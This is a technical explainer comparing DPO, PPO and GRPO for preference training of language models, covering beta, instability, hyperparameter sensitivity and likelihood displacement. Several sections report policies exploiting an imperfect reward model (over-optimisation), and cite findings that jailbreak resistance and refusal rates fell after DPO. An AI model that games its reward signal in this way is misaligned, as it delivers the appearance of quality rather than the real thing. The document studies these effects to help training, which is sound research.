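In most preference data, the chosen and rejected answers differ in many ways at once. In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available model, to prefer the answers of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to those of one with 1.5 billion. Some chosen answers were correct where the rejected ones were wrong, some were more detailed, and some explained their reasoning where the rejected ones did not. Neither Qwen model was clearly better than the Tülu model, whose average over 11 benchmarks still rose from 57.2 to 63.4. This was slightly above the 63.0 of a model trained on Tülu 3's own preference data, which came from much stronger models and GPT-4o's judgements.

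They also built 21 datasets from Qwen models of different sizes and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. In two of the datasets, answers from a 72-billion-parameter model beat answers from one with 32 or 14 billion. Training on these two datasets made the model worse, so the gap in quality isn't the only thing that matters.

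Accidental differences between the answers also affect the result. Geng and colleagues kept the same Qwen answers but had GPT-4o choose the winner of each pair, instead of always treating the larger model's answer as the winner. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.5% of pairs. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored about as well overall, but on one test its answers were around 200 characters longer on average, though nobody had asked for longer answers. Language models that act as judges tend to favour longer answers, so the researchers suspect that the labels contained this preference and DPO passed it on.

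Refusal of harmful requests also changed, although the developers were not training that behaviour. Across three benchmarks of openly unsafe requests, the model's average score barely changed, from 96.2 to 96.3. Across three benchmarks of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, its score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. A developer who tested only openly unsafe requests would have missed this drop.

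Geng and colleagues suggest that preferring the larger Qwen model's answers may have made the policy less resistant to jailbreaks, because that model is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. This can't fully explain the drop. When they used Llama models for the pairs, the larger model was the more resistant, yet the trained model's resistance still fell, to 82.0. It also fell, to 79.1, with Tülu 3's own data. The researchers suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets shared, gave the model too few useful examples of safe behaviour.

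Some evidence about unfamiliar prompts is more encouraging. In the 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues took summarisation policies trained on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles without further training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time, compared with about 61% and 57% on Reddit posts. The fall is hard to interpret because the two sets of reference summaries differ, but DPO still led PPO on the news articles.

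These studies also give little guidance on how to choose beta for a new task, partly because the same beta doesn't mean the same thing in every paper. Geng and colleagues tried betas of 5 and 10 with a version of the loss that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. Those values would barely move a model under the standard loss, but for two 200-token answers, a beta of 5 in their version is equivalent to 0.025 in the standard one.

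### When a stronger push makes answers worse

As beta is lowered, the policy drifts further from the reference model, and answer quality rises and then falls because the implicit reward is an imperfect measure of quality. The same happens in RLHF, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second, imperfect one on its labels. Optimising too hard against the second could lower the score from the first.

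DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was less obvious that it would have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, whose loss no longer widens the gap between the implicit rewards once that gap passes a fixed margin. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of beta for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

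For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. With a loose constraint, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse, while their KL divergence kept growing. The length of training therefore affects the strength of a behaviour, as beta does, and a developer who changes beta without checking intermediate versions of the model may misjudge the effects of both.

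The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF also fits these results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, it has the form

quality = d × ( a − b × log d )

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Quality rises while d is small, peaks where log d equals a / b − 1, and then declines as the logarithm grows. This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for this exact shape. The researchers used only 256 test prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The rise and fall is convincing mainly because it recurs across methods and model sizes, and they also found it with another model, Gemma2-2b, on dialogue data.

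Model size and the choice of loss both affected drift and over-optimisation. The smallest model drifted furthest at the same settings and began to get worse almost immediately. IPO generally drifted less than DPO and was less prone to over-optimisation. With the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation, which supports the argument for a fixed target. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, even though it also has a margin. IPO may have done better than SLiC because it penalises a policy for overshooting the target, while SLiC's loss is simply zero once the policy reaches the margin.

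Developers can't rely on the training figures to spot problems. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. Developers therefore have to generate answers with the model and judge them, so they lose some of the convenience of training without generating text.

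Length was again part of the problem. Implicit rewards followed answer length more closely in weaker models than in stronger ones, and more closely under a tighter KL constraint. A large beta may therefore not be the safe choice, since a policy that can change only a little may learn the simplest difference in the data. Adding a penalty for length changed the trade-off between win rate and drift, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The researchers attribute over-optimisation to preference pairs constraining the policy too little, which lets probability move to answers that appear in no pair.

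Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, call over-optimisation "well-known" and propose a remedy, PEPO. It trains several policies with a DPO-like method on separate parts of the data, then combines them pessimistically, favouring answers on which they agree. An unusual answer to which only one policy gives a high probability therefore gets little weight. The method needs neither an explicit reward model nor knowledge of how the answers in the data were produced.

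DPO's guarantee requires data that cover the answers of every possible policy, whereas PEPO's depends on how well the data cover a single policy. PEPO's proof applies to a tabular setting, where each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. It therefore doesn't account for the interference between answers that made the number of bold sections so hard to control. Barla and colleagues also report that PEPO performs well in practice, but using it requires training several policies to get one.

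## Why reinforcement learning runs are harder to keep stable

Over-optimisation can harm both DPO and RLHF, but reinforcement learning can also fail in ways that DPO cannot. DPO trains on stored pairs, which a bad update doesn't change. In PPO, a bad update makes the policy write worse answers, and the policy then trains on those answers in the next update.

### One PPO step

Each reinforcement learning step begins by sampling answers from the policy, so the training data change whenever the policy does. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), for example, used 512 sampled answers per batch for PPO. If the policy narrows its range of answers too early, it stops producing alternatives that could have led it to better ones. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that in tests with PPO, a higher learning rate raised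 accuracy faster, but accuracy fluctuated more and the policy's output lost its variety sooner.

The reward model then scores each answer. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrates.

Next, the program subtracts the KL penalty. Suppose an answer scores 1.5, the policy is twice as likely to give it as the reference model is, and beta is 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07, which leaves a reward of 1.43. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for beta in PPO, and warns that too low a value lets the policy exploit the reward model.

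A reward of 1.43 may be good for one prompt and poor for another. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward the policy will get. The advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction. If the value model predicted 1.00, the advantage is 0.43, and the update makes the answer more likely.

A simple case shows why the value model's prediction matters. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, one with a reward of 11 and the other with a reward of 10, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the better answer. Without a value model, the gradient estimate from one sampled answer is half the reward, with a plus sign for the better answer and a minus sign for the other. Each estimate is therefore 5.5 or −5, while the true gradient is their average, 0.25. Averaging over 64 samples still gives the wrong sign about 35% of the time, and averaging over 512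 does so about 13% of the time. If a value model correctly predicts the average reward of 10.5, subtracting that prediction from each reward makes both estimates exactly 0.25. If it wrongly predicts 5, the estimates are 3 and −2.5, so much of the noise remains.

The size of the rewards in this example is also arbitrary, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Rafailov and colleagues connect the problem to the log Z term that cancels out of the DPO loss. Subtracting this term from the reward would make the gradient less noisy without changing the best policy. PPO has to approximate the term with a value model, which can be hard to train. DPO doesn't need to estimate it, because it compares two answers to the same prompt.

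Finally, PPO updates the policy, usually several times per batch because new answers are expensive to generate. For each token, the program divides the current probability by the probability when the policy wrote the answer. The objective is the smaller of

ratio × advantage and clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. If a token had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.36 earns nothing more. With a negative advantage, lowering it below 0.24 earns nothing more. This removes the incentive for a large change, but it doesn't prevent one, because updates for other tokens alter the same parameters. A wider range allows more unstable updates, while a very narrow one stops the policy from learning.

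### The extra networks and settings

PPO uses four networks: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. It trains the first two, and training a network takes far more memory than running it. The value model is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DPO trains only the policy, and it needs only stored probabilities from the reference model.

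The settings that Xu and colleagues used for dialogue give an idea of the difference:

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained in the final stage | Policy | Policy and value model |
| Learning rate, in millionths | 1 | 10 for the policy, 5 for the value model |
| Beta | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Batch size | Chosen by search | 512 answers, split into 4 smaller batches |
| Passes over the prompts | 2 | 5 |
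| Sampling | None | Temperature 1.0, from the 200 likeliest tokens, up to 256 tokens per answer |
| Adjustments to the reward signal | None | Limit on reward scores, normalised advantages and values |

PPO also takes longer per batch, since the policy has to write all 512 answers first.

### The original evidence for DPO's robustness

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on Reddit summaries, starting from the same fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They varied the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, and at 1 it samples from its actual probabilities. PPO did best at temperature 0, where its summaries beat the human-written ones about 57% of the time, compared with about 61% for DPO's. They had barely tuned DPO's beta.

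At higher temperatures, DPO's win rate held up much better than PPO's, which could fall to the level of the original GPT-J. Human raters preferred PPO's summaries at temperature 1 to its summaries at temperature 0 only 17% of the time. They preferred DPO's summaries (temperature 0.25) to PPO's (temperature 0) 58% of the time.

DPO also kept its lead on the news articles when the temperature rose to 0.25, with a win rate of 31% against PPO's 23%. PPO had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, but this evidently didn't help it enough on unfamiliar text.

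These results concern the robustness of a finished model, not the stability of training. A method could produce a robust model on one run and collapse on the next. The PPO baseline may also have been poorly trained. PPO usually trains on answers sampled at a temperature close to 1, so a well-trained policy should do well at that temperature, but this one declined steeply. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the untrained base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough substitute for PPO. The 2023 paper is therefore good evidence that DPO was easier to get working, but weaker evidence about what well-tuned PPO could do.

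### How much of the instability was tuning

Xu and colleagues tested this by starting with a plain version of PPO and adding three changes in turn. One of their tests used CodeLlama-34B, a code-writing model with 34 billion parameters, on the programming problems in APPS. The policy earned a reward of 10 if its program passed every test and 0 otherwise. These are the percentages of problems that at least one of five generated programs solved:

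| | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Plain PPO more than halved the model's score on introductory problems. Advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard range, recovered nearly all of the loss. Larger batches average out more of the noise in the gradient. Using a moving reference model, a slowly updated average of the policy's own parameters, raised the scores, but the KL penalty then no longer limits the policy's total drift from the original model.

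On dialogue, plain PPO raised the average score from an independent reward model from 0.532 to 0.706, and the three changes together added only 0.012. The same settings can therefore work on one task and ruin a model on another. Xu and colleagues added the changes in a single order and reported one result for each, so we can't tell from the table how much each would contribute alone.

In a test on dialogue, DPO was less sensitive than PPO to the choice of beta. Between betas of 0.05 and 0.2, DPO's score varied only from 0.597 to 0.611, while PPO's ranged from 0.629 to 0.720. PPO's worst score was still higher than DPO's best. Much of PPO's reputation for instability came from how it was tuned, but the need for so much tuning is itself a reason to prefer DPO when it performs well enough.

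### Replacing the value model with a group

GRPO removes one source of instability by dropping the value model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if the policy attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. The update uses a clipped ratio, as in PPO.

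This saves the memory for a whole network, which developers can use for a larger policy or larger batches, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out. But GRPO usually needs many more answers per prompt. Lambert also notes that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution is penalised as much as the mistake. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. With a reward model, dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify meaningless differences, because a group whose scores differ by only 0.01 has advantages as large as one whose scores differ by 10.

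### Why long runs still collapse

Recent work has traced some collapses to the software. Large systems use an inference engine, built for speed, to generate the answers and a separate training engine to compute the gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. After "The problem states", the inference engine generated "that", while the training engine's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break.

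To isolate the effect, the researchers built an inference engine, VeXact, whose probabilities exactly match those of the training engine. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with VeXact and with an ordinary engine, using REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. With the ordinary engine, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the reward on problems from the AIME 2024 maths competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the two rewards reached 0.753 and 0.534.

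GRPO training with a smaller model also collapsed when it used the ordinary engine. The training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. With VeXact, the reward stayed at around 0.93, and runs with two other seeds were also stable.

Clipping doesn't detect the mismatch in a common implementation, where the training engine recalculates the old probabilities and the ratio therefore compares that engine only with itself. The KL estimates stayed close to those of the healthy run for the first 700 steps, even as the reward fell, so they wouldn't have alerted a developer to the problem. Using the inference engine's old probabilities instead avoided a complete collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The gradients improve the policy as the training engine computes it, but the improvement may not carry over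 to the inference engine, which writes the answers. In a check of ten early training steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their advantages, compared with none when using VeXact.

Weighting each token's update by the training engine's probability divided by the inference engine's would correct the mismatch exactly, but this ratio is enormous for a few tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated that exact correction could make their bound on the gradient's error more than 20 times larger than with no correction. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, so a tiny rounding difference can switch a token to different parts and make the mismatch much worse. Practical methods therefore cap the weights or discard suspicious tokens. Yu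 and colleagues use a tighter cap for tokens that the model is confident about, and their method had the best average across five maths benchmarks on all three models they tested. In the VeXact experiments, capping token weights and rejecting whole answers with a large mismatch also came close to the stable run, though rejection throws away some useful data.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the instability more to the size of the updates. Their 4-billion-parameter model collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch grew, and most of the corrections they tried only delayed the collapse. Cutting the learning rate from one millionth to one ten-millionth kept the mismatch small, which would not happen if the mismatch were only a fixed rounding error. They also found an early warning at around step 100, when the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens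 to between 3,000 and 4,000. Their remedy uses this growth to decide when to start halving the learning rate, and it stabilised training for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The two explanations are compatible, since a numerical mismatch can start the problem and large updates can make it grow.

All these experiments used maths problems with verifiable rewards, and some allowed answers of more than 20,000 tokens. Small errors have less chance to build up in a short preference-training run with answers of a few hundred tokens. DPO avoids this problem because the policy generates no text during training.

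### DPO's own sensitive settings

DPO can still fail badly with the wrong settings. According to Lambert, it took months to find learning rates that worked, and DPO's wider adoption then began with Zephyr-β in October 2023.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and beta. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of 16 combinations differed by about 295 points on the Elo scale, which is based on wins and losses, so the best model should win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the fine-tuned starting model by only 176 points, so a poor choice could leave the model worse than it was before preference training.

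Good settings often failed to carry over to another model size or dataset. The best settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the 4-billion-parameter model its worst result among the nine combinations that all sizes shared. With the two largest models, the best settings for one preference dataset were the worst for another. The lowest validation loss was also a poor guide to choosing a run, and for the smallest model the run with the lowest loss had the worst chat quality. Short trials were more useful. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the runs correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90. Developers can therefore abandon bad settings early, but identifying them takes a lot of compute, as evaluation accounted for 3,395 of the study's 11,849 GPU-hours.

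Later work on DPO describes far more tuning than the "virtually no tuning" of 2023. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a search over seven values of beta, then four learning rates between 0.3 millionths and 1 millionth for each of the two best values. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports needing a much higher learning rate for an 8-billion-parameter model, where 5 millionths was too slow and 50 millionths caused spikes in the gradient. Three passes over the data worked best for that model, and a fourth reduced validation accuracy by half a percentage point. Xu and colleagues stopped DPO after a single pass on code because it was making the model worse.

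Stopping time also changes what beta does. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models a run in which a pair stops having a noticeable effect once its gradient falls below some small value t, which depends partly on the learning rate and the length of training. If h is again the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of chosen over rejected, the pair stops at

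h = (1 / beta) × log( beta / t − 1 )

With t at 0.01, h is 7.8 when beta is 0.5, 22 when beta is 0.1, and 28 when beta is 0.05. At a beta of 0.03, h falls to 23, and at 0.02 the pair has no noticeable effect. A smaller beta also makes each gradient smaller, so lowering beta past a certain point makes the policy move less. This helps explain why beta can matter in practice even when every label agrees and the ideal solution doesn't depend on beta.

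Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, ran all three methods with many settings on the same two tasks: safety with a 7-billion-parameter model, and Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter one. They measured the largest gain in reward that each run achieved within a fixed range of KL divergence:

| Method | Safety, worst to best run | Summarisation, worst to best run |
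|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.51 to 1.69 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| PPO | 0.92 to 2.08 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| GRPO | 1.89 to 2.12 | 0.18 to 0.28 |

DPO was no more tolerant of changes in settings than PPO here, and GRPO's results varied least. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers varied DPO's learning rate tenfold on both tasks and GRPO's much less. DPO's lowest learning rate produced its best run on safety but all its worst runs on summarisation.

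### Variation between seeds

To test how much results vary when the settings stay the same, Monteiro Paes and colleagues repeated PPO and GRPO with five seeds and measured the area under each run's curve of reward gain against KL divergence. On safety, the standard deviation was about 2% of the average for PPO and 4% for GRPO. On summarisation, it was 13% for PPO and 15% for GRPO. They did not include DPO in this test.

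Other studies report how much DPO results vary between seeds on different tasks. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to describe its own internal activations. The average gain over five seeds was 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010, or about 11% of the gain. The legal model's accuracy over three seeds was 72.0%, plus or minus 0.6 points. None of these figures suggests that an ordinary DPO run is much more repeatable than a well-tuned PPO run, though the measures are too different for a precise comparison.

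*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, with three models, five sequences of training stages and three seeds for each. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but whether that benefit lasted when GRPO followed DPO depended on the model and the measure.

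## What the DPO loss leaves uncontrolled

A DPO run can be stable and repeatable and still train the wrong behaviour, because the loss depends only on how far the gap between two answers has widened. Here are two ways for training to lower the loss on the pair from the earlier worked example, with beta at 0.1:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.693 |
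| The chosen answer rises | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.608 |
| Both answers fall | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.555 |

The last row has the lowest loss, although the policy gives the chosen answer half as often as before training. The combined probability of the two answers fell by 0.049. That probability moved to answers outside the pair, and the DPO loss doesn't determine which ones.

The average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the loss falls, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. It sometimes appears only partway through a training run. In *ACPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that handle both images and text, the implicit reward of the chosen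 answers rose briefly and then fell steadily.

### How a preferred answer loses probability

Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single word. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with it in one token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred token, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts. These are the average results for some of the word pairs, at the point where the preferred token had lost the most:

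| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" and another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
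| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and other forms of "sure" |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability moved to harmless variants with different capitalisation or a leading space. When they had similar meanings, much of it often moved to words with the opposite meaning. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers, interference between many training examples, or the fine-tuning before DPO. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred with a single prompt and one-token answers, and results were similar without the fine-tuning.

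Their explanation is based on how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector, and each token in its vocabulary also has a vector. A token's score is the dot product of the two, and a higher score means a higher probability. A DPO step moves the text's vector along the difference between the chosen token's vector and the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, subtracting one vector from the other removes most of what they share, which may include the meaning the developer wanted to reinforce.

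A toy vocabulary with two-number vectors shows the effect. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" be (1, 1) and "Yes" be (−1, −0.5). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1), so the first number, which separates both of them from "Yes", has dropped out. Moving the text's vector four units in this direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 4 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. A model that started with 90% "No", 8% "Yes" and 2% "Never" now gives "No" 60% of the time and "Yes" 40%. The odds of "No" over "Never" have gone up about 55-fold, so the loss has fallen, but "Yes" is five times as likely as before. (Real training also changes the token vectors, which the full theorem takes into account.)

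For longer answers, the vectors at every position matter. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers with a score they call CHES:

CHES = C · R − C · C

where C is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the chosen answer, and R is the same sum over the rejected one. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. To test it, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking of a public dataset. The higher the score, the more the chosen answers' log-probability fell, and on the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the similarity of the final internal vectors. A developer therefore can't reliably find the risky pairs by looking for answers with similar wording.

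### Training a model to refuse

The most worrying result in the same paper comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused many unsafe requests and had each write two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model identified the refusals. They always labelled a refusal as preferred over a compliant answer, and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same type. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

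Both models became less likely to refuse. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs recorded only that one refusal was better than another, like a preference for "No" over "Never". Training only on pairs with two compliant answers also lowered refusal rates. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop, because the labels favoured refusal whenever one answer refused and the other complied.

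The experiment used small models and a deliberately narrow dataset. DPO often improves general instruction following, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign there, probably because an ordinary request has many good answers. However, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to make models worse at maths and reasoning, and notes that only a few answers to such problems are correct. Lost probability is therefore more likely to land on a wrong answer.

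### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked the lost probability throughout training. They trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs and regularly recorded the log-probabilities of many other answers to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases and unrelated sentences. During DPO, every type of answer they measured became less likely. Paraphrases of the chosen answers fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected ones, so the models learned something about the preference.

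DPO made the models more confident in their existing habits, good or bad. The researchers looked up the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answer, and the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves only from about −130 to −90. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the growing confidence under DPO may be why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

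They call the cause the squeezing effect. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last. One gradient step on the scores, with a step size of 1, changes the probabilities to 0.890, 0.087, 0.021 and 0.002. The rejected token lost only 0.8 percentage points, but the most likely token gained 9, nearly all of them from the two tokens in the middle. The effect is stronger when the rejected token is already unlikely and when the model is already confident.

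DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. If the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position, and training adjusts the scores directly, this upward push exactly cancels the squeezing. But two answers usually diverge after a few words, and after that the pushes act in different contexts and may not cancel. Real training also changes shared parameters instead of individual scores, which is how a single-token answer could lose probability in the "No" and "Never" experiment.

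Unlikely rejected answers can't fully explain displacement, though. In the refusal experiment, each model had written both answers itself, so neither was especially unlikely when training began, yet displacement was severe. Similarity within the pair and squeezing are probably separate causes that can add up. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) adds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is already easy to reject, because DPO doesn't weaken the downward push enough then. Squeezing may not be limited to DPO, since GRPO also pushes down poor answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and proposes a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update.

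*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of chosen answers. The average of log(policy / ref) over answers sampled from the reference model is the negative of a KL divergence. It is zero before training and can only fall. But this applies to the chosen answers only if they are typical samples from the reference model. They are close to typical when the developer has just fine-tuned that model on them, which fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that longer fine-tuning beforehand makes the decline worse. The decline is not inevitable in general, because the probability of the chosen answers rose in the pairs with the lowest CHES scores.

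### An answer that appears in no pair

Xu and colleagues use an example with three answers to argue that RLHF has a protection here that DPO lacks. The reference model gives the first two answers half the time each and never gives the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
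| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Best RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the policy's probabilities for the first two answers, the DPO loss is log( 1 + (b / a)^beta ). It reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not, so the policy can give the third answer 90% of the time without raising the loss. The best RLHF policy is the reference model rescaled by reward, so it gives zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the reference model. Xu and colleagues conclude that the solutions PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

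The second half of that conclusion depends on the zero in the reference model. A language model gives every answer some probability, however small, and DPO's derivation requires this. Suppose the reference model gives the third answer 1% of the time and splits the rest equally, beta is 0.1, and a reward model scores the first two answers 1 and 0. If it scores the third answer 0.5, the best RLHF policy gives that answer about 0.01% of the time. If it overrates the answer at 1.5, the best policy gives it 75% of the time. Both sets of scores fit the single comparison equally well. Without the zero, RLHF's protection depends on how the reward model scores answers that no rater compared, as well as on the KL penalty. For the same reason, the example does not contradict the proof by Swamy and colleagues that the two methods have the same set of optimal solutions.

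In practice the penalty can still help, because PPO applies it to the policy's outputs during training. Xu and colleagues tested this using small networks with eight prompts and eight possible answers, and comparisons that covered only some of the answers. For one answer missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated answers missing from the data, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy. PPO can sample every answer many times in a setting this small, but with a real language model it can penalise only the drift that appears in its samples.

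### Does equivalence depend on the reference model?

Yang and colleagues locate the problem in the reference model. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the best RLHF policy gives every chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires, for every pair,

log( ref(chosen) / ref(rejected) ) > −( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) / beta

Suppose 80% of raters prefer the chosen answer, beta is 1, and the reference model gives the rejected answer ten times as often as the chosen one. The left side is −2.30 and the right side is −1.39, so the condition fails. The best RLHF policy multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 4, from 0.1 to 0.4, so it still gives the rejected answer 2.5 times as often as the chosen one.

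But DPO has the same solution as RLHF. With many labels, 80% of them favouring one of two answers, the average DPO loss is lowest, at 0.500, when training multiplies that answer's odds by 4. Making the two answers equally likely would require multiplying the odds by 10, which would raise the loss to 0.556. Both methods therefore stop at odds of 0.4, even though the condition fails. The substitution central to DPO's derivation is an identity, so it holds whichever answer the reference model favours. Yang and colleagues concede this in an appendix, where they also concede that RLHF can end up favouring the rejected answer.

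Their proof that the condition is necessary starts from the best RLHF policy and shows that widening the gap on a pair that violates the condition lowers the DPO loss. This step counts only labels in which the chosen answer wins. With such labels, widening the gap lowers the loss on every pair, including those that meet the condition, so the argument doesn't depend on the condition. The other half of the proof assumes labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, under which the rejected answer sometimes wins. The necessity proof therefore demonstrates the known problem of unanimous labels, which is unrelated to the quality of the reference model.

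The theorem therefore fails as a claim about ideal solutions, but the paper's analysis of finite training is more useful. DPO's gradient weakens as the policy improves on the reference model, regardless of which answer the policy favours. In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that Yang and colleagues measured, the reference log-odds varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 46.7. With beta at 0.1, the weight w for a pair that starts at −46.7 falls from 0.5 to about 0.009 by the time the two answers are equally likely. Training may well stop before that point, with a low loss on the pair and the rejected answer still more likely. If all the labels agree, the ideal solution would eventually reverse every such pair, so which pairs still favour the rejected answer depends on the starting point and the length of training.

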